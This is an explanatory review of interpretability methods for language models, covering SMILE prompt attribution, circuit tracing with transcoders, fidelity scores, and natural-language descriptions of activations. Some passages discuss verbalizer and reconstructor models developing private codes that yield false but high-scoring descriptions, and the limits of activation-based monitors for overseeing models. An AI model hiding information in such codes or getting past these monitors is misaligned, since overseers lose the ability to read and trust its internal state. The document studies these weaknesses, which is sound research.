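SMILE is a variant of LIME that measures change with statistical distances. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, applied it to language models to find out which words in a prompt most affect the answer:

1. Send the original prompt to the model and keep the answer as a baseline.
2. Make altered prompts by removing or changing words, and collect the model's answer to each.
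3. Measure how far each answer is from the baseline with the Word Mover's Distance. This treats words as points in a space where similar words are close together, and finds the least movement that turns one text's words into the other's.
4. Measure the distance between each altered prompt and the original in the same way, and give the closest prompts the most weight.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the change in the answer from the words left in the prompt.

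This is LIME's local fit with the change in the answer in place of the answer itself.

The table shows the agreement for the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", with 32 altered prompts for each model.

| Model | Weighted R² | Adjusted for number of words | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.710 | 0.641 | 0.0388 |
| LLaMA | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.0368 |
| Claude | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.0265 |

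Claude has both the lowest error and the lowest R² because the amount its answers changed varied less. The error and R² columns imply a variance of about 0.087 for Claude and 0.134 for GPT.

These scores come from a single prompt, and Dehghani scored each surrogate on the same 32 altered prompts used to fit it. Keeping or removing each of the prompt's six words gives only 64 combinations, so the fit may have covered up to half of them. A hundred-word prompt would be a much harder test.

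The surrogate also predicts only the size of a change. It may show that removing "life" alters the answer a great deal, but not what the new answer will be. Even with an R² of 1, readers couldn't work out the model's output from it, so it would be an incomplete explanation of what the model writes.

Another weakness is that SMILE discards altered prompts when the change in the answer could be due to chance. This removes some noise, but it also removes evidence the surrogate needs, because a word is probably unimportant if deleting it doesn't change the answer.

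Dehghani also compared the highlighted words with those people had marked as important. The highlighting ranked a marked word above an unmarked one 84% to 88% of the time, but this measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

### Replacing part of the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, fitted a surrogate to a language model's internal parts. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A typical layer of such a model has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The researchers replaced the MLPs:

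1. They ran the model on text to obtain the inputs and outputs of its MLPs.
2. They trained another network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs. It consists of up to millions of units called features, and the training penalises it for having many of them active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
3. They substituted the transcoder's outputs for those of the MLPs and left the attention components in place.

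In the resulting replacement model, few features are active at a time, so people can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. In a small 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active for each token. For example, one feature responded to the word "digital".

With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers tested only prompts for which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Small errors also build up, because each layer receives input that the earlier replacements have distorted.

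### Exact agreement through error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that all its internal activity and outputs exactly match the original model's on that prompt. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and some scaling factors at their values in the original model.

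Adding error terms can make any surrogate agree exactly with the black box, however bad the surrogate is. On the loan grid, count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. "Always reject" gives 0 for the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, whom the bank approves. An error term of 1 makes the match exact but doesn't explain why the bank approved the applicant. The rule "approve when income exceeds debt" needs no correction for this applicant, although it needs an error term of −1 for each of the four exceptions. Both corrected surrogates match the black box exactly, but "always reject" depends much more on its error terms.

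The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* also cannot show where the error terms come from. A graph's arrows show how the prompt's tokens and the active features affect each other and the output, but no arrows lead into an error term.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph traced each letter to the right word, but "National" had hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns.

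### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph's influence comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and scale the weights so that those leading into each node add up to 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definitions:

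- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error term.

If A is the matrix of scaled weights, the influence along paths of every length is

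B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The replacement score is the total of B's entries from the tokens to the output.

Suppose a token affects a feature, that feature affects a second feature, and the second feature affects the output. If the two features and the output each receive 10% of their input from error terms, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A long chain of small errors therefore lowers the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

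This helps to explain an example in *Circuit Tracing*. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same for completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 for replacement. Separate transcoders produce longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. With those lengths, the simple chain would give replacement scores of about 0.40 for the separate transcoders and 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder.

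Shrinking a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58. The diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues' paper are simpler still, since they group similar features and omit parts that the researchers consider necessary but boring. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions of both scores, which count only the grouped features as explained.

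### Testing the mechanism

High scores do not show that the replacement model works the same way as the original, because external fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change a feature's activity inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest a last digit of 2.

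More systematic tests also gave mixed results. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off. One layer after a change, the effects in the corrected replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often but seemed to match its mechanism slightly less well, as measured by the effects of changes.

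### Later measurements

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces software for training transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are better than the example scores in *Circuit Tracing*, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison does not establish that the method has improved.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measured agreement for models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. For the smallest model, the replacement's top token matched on 98.7% of tokens. The same study also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

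Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the replacement give to token t. This detects differences that leave the top token unchanged. The study concludes from the 98.7% match that a poor replacement cannot be why a certain circuit was missing from the smallest model. The match makes that less likely, but a replacement can produce the right token by another route.

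The 2026 study of turn-averaged features computed both graph scores on 300 conversations. The features with the highest scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error than an alternative (0.167 versus 0.162). A surrogate that copies internal activity more closely therefore does not necessarily explain more of the path to the output.

The choice of transcoder can determine what researchers conclude about a model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to steer open models towards a different rhyme by changing transcoder features. With transcoders from one source, the new word became between 100,000 and 10 million times as likely, and its probability reached 0.48 to 0.85. With finished transcoders from another source, it became 3.8 to 157 times as likely, and its probability never exceeded 0.000005. The size of the effect depended on the transcoder, so anyone who had tried only one source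 could have mistaken a property of the surrogate for a property of the black box.

### Translating activity into words

An activation is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second language model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. According to Anthropic, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot check the description directly and instead count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

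The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is R² extended to lists of numbers, with squared distances in place of squared differences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of texts, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that improved the reconstructions, and the score rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

A false description can still get a high score. Suppose a bank's neural network represents an applicant's income, and the verbalizer always writes "high income" for a low one and "low income" for a high one. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap them back, so the reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify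 an activation while describing it wrongly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewording the descriptions. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor did not depend on exact wording. However, translation would preserve a consistent swap of "high" and "low".

They also compared the descriptions with the original text and found many false statements. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby positions. On average, deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The share of false statements stayed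 roughly constant during training while the reconstruction score rose.

An editing experiment gives better evidence that some descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

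### Testing individual claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description. The test changes one claim to a false alternative, runs the reconstructor again and measures the drop in the score. This score is based on the cosine similarity between the real activation and the reconstruction:

score = (similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

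A publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims, and changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases and by more than 0.02 in 4.2%. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it mostly reflected the general subject.

The other 98% of the claims may still be true, since a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. The test also misses many claims that do matter. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be low, at about 7.5% instead of 2.1%.

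Dingeto also trained verbalizers on small artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Changing the coded words affected the original reconstructor 53% to 89% of the time, but affected an independently trained one only 8% to 23% of the time. Both reconstructors still relied on true claims. An independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check, because the original reconstructor's score cannot distinguish a shared code from an accurate description.

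Dingeto proposes to remedy this by training the black box itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A probe (a simple linear classifier) can then check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims but still get a high reconstruction score, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model without the extra training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, and the method changes the model it is meant to explain.

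### Scoring descriptions with a reader

A description can also be scored by what a reader can predict from it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) converts an activation back into an approximation of the source text, then gives that text to a separate question-answering model. This second model does not change during training, so it cannot develop a private code with the converter. Across six types of text, the method recovered the general meaning up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better. This tests how much of the source text the activation preserves, but a model may store a detail without using it.

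The same approach works for individual neurons. A researcher describes when a neuron is active, then tests whether a reader can use the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that the company Goodfire produced automated descriptions that predict neurons' behaviour, but questions whether the choice of prompts makes the neurons look easier to interpret than they are. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on common texts may fail on rare ones.

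### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus away from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their answers reveals less.

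Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already builds monitors for its models on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is sensible given the evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and from Dingeto. The descriptions are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a specific accusation against a model needs support from another method.

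*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Some researchers remain more optimistic about understanding mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly readable, so researchers can study them directly without first training a replacement. In one older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% were. If the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could avoid the errors that a transcoder introduces, though they would still have to test their descriptions of the neurons.
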